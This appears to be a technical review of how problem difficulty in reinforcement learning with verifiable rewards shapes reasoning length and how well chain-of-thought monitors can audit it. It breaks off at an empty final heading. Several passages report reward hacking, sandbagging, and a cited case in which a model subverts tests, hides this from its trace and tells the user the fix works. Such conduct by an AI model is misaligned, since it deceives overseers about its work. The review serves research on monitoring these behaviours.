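# How the difficulty of training problems shapes the reasoning of AI models trained by reinforcement learning, and how easily that reasoning can be audited

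## Background: training on checkable problems, difficulty, and reasoning that can be audited

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. This working, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. Developers train models to produce it largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check answers.

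Developers can train a model on problems it nearly always solves, problems it almost never solves, or a mix, and they usually choose with efficiency in mind. That choice may also affect how the model reasons and whether anyone can check its reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of this. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, and after training on the hard set, its reasoning traces gave a monitoring model markedly less useful information. A model of that size is very small by current standards, and most of the other direct evidence comes from models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

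### One step of training

One example of a checkable problem is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", to which the answer is 24. In one training step, the model receives this question along with a few dozen others and writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A checking program, the verifier, extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with 24. If 6 of 16 rollouts match, those six receive a reward of 1 and the other ten receive 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the word choices in the six become slightly more probable and those in the ten slightly less. The size of the adjustment depends on each rollout's "advantage", which is how far its reward is from the group's average. Training then continues with the next batch of questions.

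*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run of this kind, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes the within-group comparison just described. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that simple rules could check it. For code, a compiler ran the program against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to rollouts that enclosed their reasoning in the prescribed tags. DeepSeek deliberately did not reward the content of that reasoning, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit the model.

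*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the method as checking the final answer and ignoring the steps that led to it. For the divisor question, a rollout gets a reward of 1 whether it factorises 360 correctly, makes two errors that cancel out, or makes a lucky guess. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this limitation in an artificial setting, where the rules behind each decision exist as code and a program can determine exactly whether a reason the model cites affected the decision. When comparing a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one, a check on outcomes alone ranked them wrongly 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. The result hardly depends on this narrow setting, because a reward computed from the answer cannot distinguish between two explanations that end in the same answer.

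### Difficulty as a pass rate

Difficulty in RLVR is measured by the pass rate, *p*, rather than by school grade or competition level. The pass rate is the probability that a rollout from the current model is correct. *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and estimates *p* from 16 rollouts per problem. With 6 correct answers out of 16, the divisor question has an estimated pass rate of 0.375. A larger model might answer the same question correctly all 16 times, which would make its estimated pass rate 1, the easiest possible for that model.

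The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows how much a problem's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. Before training, two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted the same pool of mathematics and coding problems. The smaller model solved 32.4% of the mathematics problems on all 16 attempts, and the larger model did so for 42.0%. On the coding problems, the smaller model solved 24% on all 8 attempts and the larger model 45.4%. *SPEED-RL* (2025) gave one set of 1,000 mathematics problems to models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with 50 attempts per problem. The smaller model never solved about 34% of them, and the larger model never solved 25.8%.

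Training also changes the pass rate. On the problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average pass rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In *CurveRL* (2026), pass rates across a training set start clustered near zero and spread upwards as training goes on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports problems that a model failed in all 256 attempts before training and could sometimes solve afterwards.

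The measure has weaknesses that matter when comparing experiments. One is sampling error. A problem that a model solves one time in twenty will still show 0 out of 16 in about 44% of measurements, and a pipeline that drops "impossible" problems will then drop it. The sampling method also matters. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) examined problems that models of 3 to 12 billion parameters had failed on all six random attempts, and found that 10–29% of them could be solved with a deterministic way of generating text that used the same amount of compute. The length limit matters too. Bounhar and colleagues resampled 256 problems with a pass rate of zero, raised the cap on the response from 16,000 to 42,000 tokens (word fragments), and found that a significant fraction became solvable.

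A problem with a middling pass rate can also be flawed. Human reviewers of the Skywork pool found that items such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", with no options to choose from, had passed the difficulty filter. A model must therefore have produced the "correct" answer at least once in 16 tries. The developers suspect that the model had memorized similar examples or that the answer was easy to guess.

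Papers also define "easy" and "hard" differently. Xiong and colleagues call a problem easy if the model solves it in at least 8 of 16 attempts. *CurveRL* calls a problem easy only if the model solves it in all 2,048 attempts, and hard if the model solves it in at most half of them. A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 is therefore easy in the first paper and medium in the second.

### The mix and the order

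A difficulty mix is the distribution of pass rates over the training problems, meaning how many are near 0, near 1, or in between. A curriculum is a rule for when problems of each difficulty appear in training. The two are easy to confuse because many developers change both at once, but one can change without the other. For example, a developer can present the same set of mostly easy problems in random order or from easiest to hardest.

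Bounhar and colleagues used a skewed mix and a curriculum in separate stages. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a set with an unusually large share of moderately easy problems, drawn in random order. They then switched to a different, harder set, starting with moderately solvable problems before bringing in the harder ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a more elaborate curriculum. Its developers first removed every problem that the model already solved on every attempt. For each subject they then set a target pass rate, drew problems whose pass rates followed a bell curve around it, and lowered the target steadily during training. When progress stalled, they measured all the pass rates again with the best version of the model so far and built a new curriculum.

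That last step is useful because pass rates rise during training, so a fixed list of problems becomes easier for the model. A list that starts with plenty of medium problems will, some thousands of steps later, include many easy ones. In experiments on the effect of "medium" problems, the label usually refers to difficulty at the start of training.

### Overthinking, shortcuts and reward hacking

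Research on training difficulty often discusses three habits of reasoning models. One is overthinking, which is reasoning that continues without improving the answer. The standard example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). When asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 after 39 tokens but continued to 901 tokens, producing 13 solutions in all, including conversions into binary and Roman numerals. Across three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, the first solution already contained the right answer in more than 92% of the cases where the models reached it at all.

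Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They took correct traces from four reasoning models, cut each one off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They could remove between 61% and 93% of the steps, counting from the end, and still get the right answer. This somewhat overstates the waste, because the removable share fell to between 31% and 60% when another model, GPT-4o-mini, had to answer from the same shortened traces. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a model's familiarity with its own style. But a model that could solve the problem without writing anything would produce a similar gap, and its trace would then be a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

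A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without the reasoning the problem was meant to require. For example, a model may recall the answer to an old competition problem, in which case the check still works correctly because the answer is right. Reward hacking goes further and exploits a flaw in the check itself. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes it as optimising for "the verifier's acceptance criteria rather than the intended task objective". Suppose a task calls for a function that sorts lists, and the verifier tests it on three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers passes every test without doing any sorting.

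A shortcut around the reasoning can also exploit a hole in the check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites experiments in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted this because it tested only whether the given examples were labelled correctly.

Whether anyone notices a hack can depend on the model's reasoning trace. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models coding tasks that no legitimate program could complete, so any model that passed the tests must have hacked them. In one trace, the model considers tampering with how the tests measure time and writes that this is arguably cheating. Another trace contains no hint of anything improper, even though the model subverts the tests and tells the user that the fix is in place.

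### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A trace can fail an auditor in two different ways, and an invented example shows both. Suppose the divisor question is multiple choice, with 18, 20, 24 and 30 as options A to D, and the prompt includes a line in which a professor recommends D. The model wrongly answers D because of the professor's recommendation, but its trace reads: "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. Add one to each exponent and multiply: 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. The answer is D." This trace is legible, and it looks like honest work with one mistake (the first factor should be 4), but it is not faithful, because it leaves out the recommendation that produced the answer.

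Now suppose that the trace reads "432 C; vm D; vm ≻; D", where "vm" is a private shorthand for the professor's remark and the third item records that the remark outweighs the calculation. This trace is faithful, since it includes everything that mattered, but it is not legible to a reader who doesn't know the shorthand. Real traces can also become hard to read. R1-Zero, which was trained with no reward on the content of its reasoning, mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. That kind of reward affects only legibility, so a trace could be written in fluent English and still leave out the professor's remark.

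Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, human or machine, can detect a particular fact about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful trace in French, which is useless to a monitor that knows no French. Monitorability also does not require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the computation, but a monitor that knows basic multiplication loses no information. OpenAI therefore tracks monitorability and treats faithfulness as relevant only so far as it affects monitorability, partly because nobody has a workable way to measure complete faithfulness.

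### The hint test and its score

To measure monitorability, experimenters need cases where they know what influenced the answer, and they usually create these by planting the influence. They ask a multiple-choice question many times without a hint and many times with one, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours D. If D becomes more common with the hint, the hint is changing answers. A monitor then reads each trace and judges whether the hint affected the choice. Guan and colleagues always tell the monitor that the model received the hint, even when it did not, so that the monitor can distinguish the two cases only by reading the trace.

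Guan and colleagues, and later Xiong and colleagues, score monitors by g-mean², the product of the true positive rate (the share of affected cases the monitor flags) and the true negative rate (the share of unaffected cases it clears). A monitor that flags 80 of 100 affected cases and clears 90 of 100 unaffected ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every affected case but clears no unaffected ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Flagging at random half the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

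Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because if 95 of 100 traces came from affected cases, a monitor that flags everything would be 95% accurate. The product of the two rates does not rise or fall merely because affected cases become more or less common. This matters because models differ in how often they follow hints, and the same model changes during training. But the product treats both kinds of error alike, so a monitor that misses 20% of affected cases and falsely flags 10% of unaffected ones gets the same 0.72 as one that misses 10% and falsely flags 20%. Missed cases usually matter more for safety, so the two rates are worth reading separately.

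Hint tests have to allow for the chance that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model choosing among four options guesses when it has no hint, and picks D 25% of the time. When a hint points to D, the model follows it in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks D 85% of the time. From the 60-point rise, an experimenter who sees only the answers can infer that the hint accounts for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers, though the true share is 80/85, or 94%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the D answers gets a true positive rate of 1, and one that flags fewer gets a proportionally lower rate, so flagging half gives about 0.71. This standard is lenient, since a monitor can score 1 and still miss a fair number of the answers the hint affected. For the true negative rate, Guan and colleagues take the geometric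 mean of the rate on runs without a hint and the rate on runs where the model saw the hint but answered differently, so that good results on the first group cannot hide poor ones on the second.

The score becomes unreliable when hints have little effect. During a large training run at OpenAI, g-mean² seemed to fall in a test of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. In their 2026 follow-up, Guan and colleagues attributed the fall to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining "affected" cases were ordinary wrong answers that had accumulated by chance. They now use one batch of samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and a separate batch to compute the score. Under that rule, too few questions were valid from about step 600 onwards to report a score, and the apparent decline disappeared. A comparison of models trained on easy and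 on hard problems could have the same error whenever one model responds to hints much less than the other.

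## How a problem's pass rate sets its weight in training

Two problems in the same batch can change a model by very different amounts, even though each gets the same number of rollouts and each correct answer earns the same reward of 1. GRPO calculates advantages by comparing the rewards of rollouts for the same problem, so the advantages depend on how many of those rollouts succeeded.

### The advantage formula

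Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect on a problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced the critic with the average reward of the group. GRPO subtracts this average from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group differ:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

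Let *p* be the share of correct rollouts in the group. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct rollout lies 1 − p above the mean, and a wrong one lies p below it. Dividing each by the standard deviation gives the only two values the advantage can take:

correct rollout: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong rollout: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

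*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same pair. For the divisor question, which the model got right in 6 of 16 rollouts, each correct rollout gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The two sides always balance, because 6 × 1.29 equals 10 × 0.77 apart from rounding. With groups of eight, the values are:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Group standard deviation |
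|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

The exact numbers vary slightly between implementations. For example, *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, the number of rollouts in the group. This lowers the advantage of a lone success from 2.65 to 2.47.

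The share of successes in one group is also an estimate of the problem's pass rate. In a group of eight, the lowest share that produces any signal is 1/8, so the credit for a correct answer can't exceed 2.65. If the group were large enough to measure a pass rate of 0.05 exactly, the credit would be √19, or about 4.36. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this error is systematic, with small groups giving correct answers too little credit on hard problems and too much on easy ones.

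### Why a rare success has so much influence

Even with that underestimate, the only correct rollout in a group of eight gets seven times the advantage of each correct rollout in a group where seven are correct. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens in that single correct rollout more probable, whether or not they helped produce the answer.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) raises the concern that, on hard problems, GRPO can amplify successes that came from a shortcut or from incomplete reasoning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard geometry problem whose answer is 40. In one rollout, it sets up the wrong equation, abandons it and writes that the angle is probably 40 degrees. The other seven rollouts are wrong, including one that reasons correctly until a slip in the last line.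 The guess gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete proof would have received in its place, and the nearly correct solution gets −0.38.

The group as a whole does not gain weight in the same way. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update from one group is the product of a direction, which points from the average wrong rollout towards the average correct one, and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.50 for four in eight. Other things being equal, the group with a lone success therefore moves the model about two-thirds as far as the evenly split group.

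When only one rollout in a group succeeds, the part of the update that makes text more likely comes entirely from that rollout. If four rollouts succeed by different routes, their quirks partly average out and what they have in common remains. With only one success, the group provides no way to separate the sound steps from the accidental ones.

GRPO limits how much each batch can change a token's probability. *DAPO* (2025) explains that most algorithms of this kind stop raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the batch was generated, so a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%. One lucky guess therefore cannot change a model much, though guesses of the same kind could add up if they were rewarded over many steps.

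Researchers disagree about whether rare successes should count for this much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division by the standard deviation for giving very easy and very hard questions extra weight, and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division. Under Dr. GRPO, a group with one success in eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. The single success still gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each success in the evenly split group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), by contrast, deliberately amplifies rare correct answers on hard problems.

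The choice may matter little for accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a model with 8 billion parameters performed similarly with division by the group's standard deviation, division by the whole batch's standard deviation, and no division at all. The comparison measured how often the model was right, so it doesn't show whether the choice changes how the model reasons.

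### Groups that carry no signal

If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. (Some versions of GRPO also penalise drift from the starting model, and that penalty still applies.)

The probability of a zero-variance group follows from the pass rate. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group carries any signal is what remains:

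chance of signal = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is about 99% at a pass rate of 0.5. It falls to 57% at 0.9 and 34% at 0.05. It is zero at a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, regardless of the number of rollouts.

Consider a dataset in which 40% of the problems have a pass rate of 0.9, 30% have 0.5 and 30% have 0.05. With groups of eight, 37% of all groups carry no signal, and the rest have a different mix from the file:

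| Pass rate | Share of the file | Chance of signal | Share of groups with signal | Same share, weighted by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 57% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 99% | 48% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 34% | 16% | 14% |

The hard problems make up almost a third of the file but only about a sixth of the groups the model learns from. Using 16 rollouts per problem instead of 8 changes the shares of groups with signal to 41%, 38% and 21%, so two experiments with identical training data can have different effective difficulty mixes.

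These shares count groups and do not measure gradient size. The last column weights each group by its standard deviation, the multiplier in Bay and Yearick's result, which gives the middling problems more than half of the total. The weighted shares still only approximate gradient size, because the size of an update also depends on how much the correct and wrong rollouts differ, which varies by problem.

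The loss of signal is similar on real data. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of 8, and 17% would still yield none with groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts gave nearly the same result as the formula, 43%.

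The share also changes as the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the proportion of problems with all rollouts correct kept rising during training. In *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026), the share of problems with mixed results dropped sharply partway through GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because the model had already learned many of them.

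### How developers filter by difficulty

Zero-variance groups take as much compute to generate as any others. They also weaken the update, because the batch average includes their zeros, and make it noisier, because fewer problems contribute to it. Developers therefore try to keep very easy and very hard problems out of training.

Some developers filter problems before training starts. They have the starting model attempt every problem several times, then keep the problems whose pass rates fall within a chosen range. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, and forms of this filter were used to train models such as Phi-4, INTELLECT-2 and Seed-Thinking 1.5. However, the measurements go out of date as pass rates change during training.

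Online filtering measures pass rates with the current model instead. At each step, the training program keeps a problem's group of rollouts only if its pass rate falls within the band. A simple version trains on the remaining groups, so the batch shrinks. Dynamic sampling, the version in *DAPO*, keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full. It removes only groups whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect.

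*DAPO* tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, by adding techniques to plain GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. The other techniques were already in place, so the gain may not carry over to plain GRPO.

Dynamic sampling raises the number of useful groups per update without changing the mix of problems they come from. In the example dataset, with groups of eight, 36% of the useful groups would come from easy problems, 48% from middling ones and 16% from hard ones, under both dynamic sampling and plain GRPO. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling discards most groups from very hard and very easy problems and so concentrates training on a narrow middle band, but plain GRPO learns nothing from the discarded groups either.

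A narrower band does change the proportions. If the training program used groups of 16 on the same dataset and kept only those with a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7, about 98% of the kept groups would come from the problems with a pass rate of 0.5, and almost none from the hard ones. The program would keep only 28% of groups, so the model would have to generate about three and a half groups for each one kept.

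*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested two milder filters on its 8-billion-parameter model. One left zero-variance groups out of the calculation without replacing them, and the other permanently dropped any problem once its pass rate reached 0.9. Each raised the performance level that the training curve was approaching. But when the researchers later removed components from their full recipe one at a time, most versions reached a similar final level and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it.

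### A test of online filtering

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared different bands of pass rates. They began with a theoretical argument for problems of middling difficulty. They treat the amount there is to learn as the gap between the starting model and the best model that training could reach under a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They derive a lower bound on this gap of p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate and β is the weight of the penalty. The bound is largest at a pass rate of 0.5.

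The derivation assumes a heavy penalty (large β) and does not hold under a light one. At β = 0.1, for example, the exact expression behind the bound is largest near a pass rate of 0.1, which would favour hard problems. The case for problems of middling difficulty therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

Bae and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to imitate about 1,100 correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They then ran GRPO for 256 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The online filter replaced rejected problems until each batch was full, so every run trained on batches of the same size. They tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school-competition to olympiad problems.

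| Groups kept (3B model) | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 20.2 |
| All groups (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| One-sided filters (removing only easy or only hard problems) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

Scores rose as the band narrowed, then levelled off. All the one-sided filters did worse than no filter. The gain was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 39.6 with plain GRPO and 41.8 with the band from 0.3 to 0.7. The paper's headline 12-point gain on the AMC benchmark compares the 7B model trained with the filter to the same model before GRPO. The gain over plain GRPO on that benchmark was about 5 points.

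Some of these differences are probably noise. Removing only the all-wrong groups gave 24.9 and removing only the all-right groups gave 24.2, but removing both gave 27.3. Groups with uniform answers carry no signal about correctness, and their only other signal came from small rewards for formatting and for writing in English, so it is hard to see why removing one kind should lower the score by a point or two when removing both raises it. The AIME test had only 30 problems, so the largest gain on it at 3B, from 3.3 to 13.3, is three more correct answers. The steady rise across the balanced bands is better evidence than any single score.

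Online filtering did better than filtering before training. With the same pass-rate band of 0.2 to 0.8, online filtering scored 29.8, while selecting problems in advance scored 26.3 when the starting model measured the pass rates and 28.4 when a stronger 7B model did. Bae and colleagues also tested the starting model on the batches chosen during training, and its pass rate was lower on later batches. The filter had chosen harder problems as the model in training improved, while that model continued to succeed on about half of its attempts.

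Filtering to the band from 0.4 to 0.6 also let the 3B model exceed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many updates. But few groups fell within that band, so filling each batch took many more rollouts and total training time increased.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. *Prompt replay* (2026) found that favouring problems with pass rates near 0.5 made a model improve faster at first, but plain GRPO eventually caught up. In *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), a related algorithm with online filtering scored below the unfiltered baseline at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, although the filter was not the only difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs.

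*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) contradicts the finding on one-sided filters. Its 8-billion-parameter model did best when trained only on problems with pass rates above 0 and below 0.5. It averaged 60.74, compared with 59.89 with no filter and 59.44 with easy problems only. These differences are small, and the problems were filtered before training rather than during it. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) adds that the learning rate and the number of problems per step can change which selection method looks better, and that earlier comparisons had apparently not varied them. There is strong evidence that zero-variance groups waste computation, but much weaker evidence about which of the remaining problems a developer should prefer.

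In this work, researchers judge difficulty filters by accuracy and by the computation needed to reach it. *DAPO* justifies dynamic sampling by efficiency and stability, and Bae and colleagues justify their narrower bands by faster learning and higher scores. Bounhar and colleagues argue that removing easy problems also makes reasoning longer, but they too describe its usual purpose as training efficiency. Developers adopted these filters to save computation and did not consider the reasoning trace when choosing them.

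## Why reasoning gets longer or shorter during training

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and researchers often took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* proposes instead that the growth is largely a side effect of how the training algorithm treats wrong answers. If that is right, the mix of easy and hard training problems directly affects length, because it determines how often the model is wrong.

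### How PPO's loss depends on length

The argument is clearest for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, uses a critic. At each token, the critic estimates the reward the response will get, and a token's advantage depends on how that estimate changes afterwards. A setting, λ (lambda), controls how much each change counts for earlier tokens. A change counts in full for the token where it happens, λ times as much for the token before, λ² times for the token before that, and so on. Developers often set λ to 0.95.

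Consider a response of T tokens whose only reward comes at the end. Let R be the surprise at the last token, meaning the reward minus the critic's estimate just before it. With λ at 0.95, the weights on R (1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on) add up to 1/(1 − λ), or 20, in any long response. A token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of R. If the critic's estimate barely changes along the way, the advantages of all the tokens add up to about 20R, however long the response is. Averaging over the tokens then divides this sum by T. The loss, which training tries to lower, is proportional to the negative of that average:

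average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

A wrong answer with a reward of −0.5 has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so the longer answer has the lower loss. A right answer with a reward of +1 has a loss of −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000, so the shorter answer has the lower loss. Training changes how likely the model is to write similar responses. It discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long wrong ones, and reinforces short right answers more strongly than long right ones. At λ = 1, the main term of the loss no longer depends on length, though errors in the critic's estimates can then grow with length.

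Part of the length effect comes from a common coding choice in the averaging step. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that five popular open-source implementations of PPO divide the loss by response length, although the standard PPO formula does not.

The result also depends on assumptions about the critic. It includes an error term of up to ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. The main term shrinks as responses get longer but this bound does not, so in theory the error could outweigh the effect. The bound is pessimistic, though, because rises and falls in the estimate largely cancel out.

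A more serious assumption is that R always has the same sign as the reward. If the critic learned to predict −0.5 on a problem the model cannot solve, R would be zero and the push towards longer responses would disappear. *Concise Reasoning* argues that a penalty in the critic's training keeps its estimates too close to zero for this to happen. A critic with a different starting point can behave differently. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), PPO with λ at 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model made responses much shorter from the start of training, and accuracy fell too.

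### Training on four problems at a time

*Concise Reasoning* tested the analysis on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The first experiment used PPO on four olympiad problems that the model had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response got a reward of −0.5, and responses grew longer as the loss fell.

The paper treats this correlation as direct evidence that lowering the loss drives the growth in length. But with a constant negative reward, the formula makes the loss fall whenever T rises, so the two curves would move together whatever caused the growth. The growth itself is more informative, because the model earned no credit for right answers and so cannot have learned that longer reasoning solves these problems.

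The second experiment used three sets of four AIME problems, with mean pass rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16, estimated from 64 attempts per problem. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose in all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO, so length fell even when the mean pass rate was as low as 0.16. The middle set shares two problems with each of the others, and training on so few problems may have taught the model those particular solutions. These experiments compare problems the model never solves with problems it sometimes solves, and they give no sign that length rises steadily with difficulty.

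### Wrong answers run longer

If training discourages short wrong answers, wrong answers should be long. On the MATH-500 benchmark of competition problems, the same 1.5B model did average more tokens when wrong (11,519) than when right (3,518). On the 2024 AIME, the averages were 14,269 and 7,462. But the gap also appears in models without this kind of training. *Concise Reasoning* reports 1,107 tokens for wrong answers and 529 for right ones from Phi-4 on MATH-500. Harder problems probably account for some of the gap, since they take longer and produce more mistakes.

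In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed that confound by sampling 128 responses to each problem and comparing them with one another. Longer responses were still less accurate, both for a 7B model without long-reasoning training and for a 1.5B reasoning model. The long failures typically began with an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong method. When they cut wrong responses off after the first 20% and let the model continue from there, it was in most cases already much less likely to succeed than if it had started again. Much of the extra length therefore comes from the model continuing after it has gone wrong, and would exist without any bias in the loss function.

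Long responses are a stronger sign of failure in some models than in others. Zhai and colleagues sorted responses to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% among fairly short responses and fell to 44% in the longest tenth, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84% right in its longest tenth.

Longer reasoning can also make a model's most common answer correct more often while lowering its average accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several versions of the same models with different length penalties. A 4B model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when trained without a penalty, which led to responses of more than 12,000 tokens. As responses got longer, the models' most common answers were correct on more problems, but their answers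 also varied more from one attempt to the next, so average accuracy stopped rising or fell.

### Hard problems first, then solvable ones

Based on its analysis, *Concise Reasoning* proposes training in two phases. The first phase uses hard problems to improve the model's ability, even though responses will get longer. The second phase uses problems that the model solves at least occasionally, which should shorten responses without reducing that ability.

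The main experiments test only the second phase. They start from the 1.5B and 7B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already reasoned at length, and train them with PPO on just eight problems from the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels.

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
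| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by one to three points on every mathematics benchmark, although the paper describes it as preserved or improved. Average accuracy rose only because of a large gain on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The researchers also chose the reported versions from points in training where responses were short and accuracy was reasonable.

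The shortening carried over from eight mathematics problems to physics and biology questions, so the model had learned more than short solutions to those eight problems. But the results don't show how much of the shortening came from the problems' difficulty and how much came from further PPO training with mostly positive rewards. To tell these apart, the experiment needed a comparison run with harder problems in the second phase and everything else the same.

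### Why GRPO behaves differently

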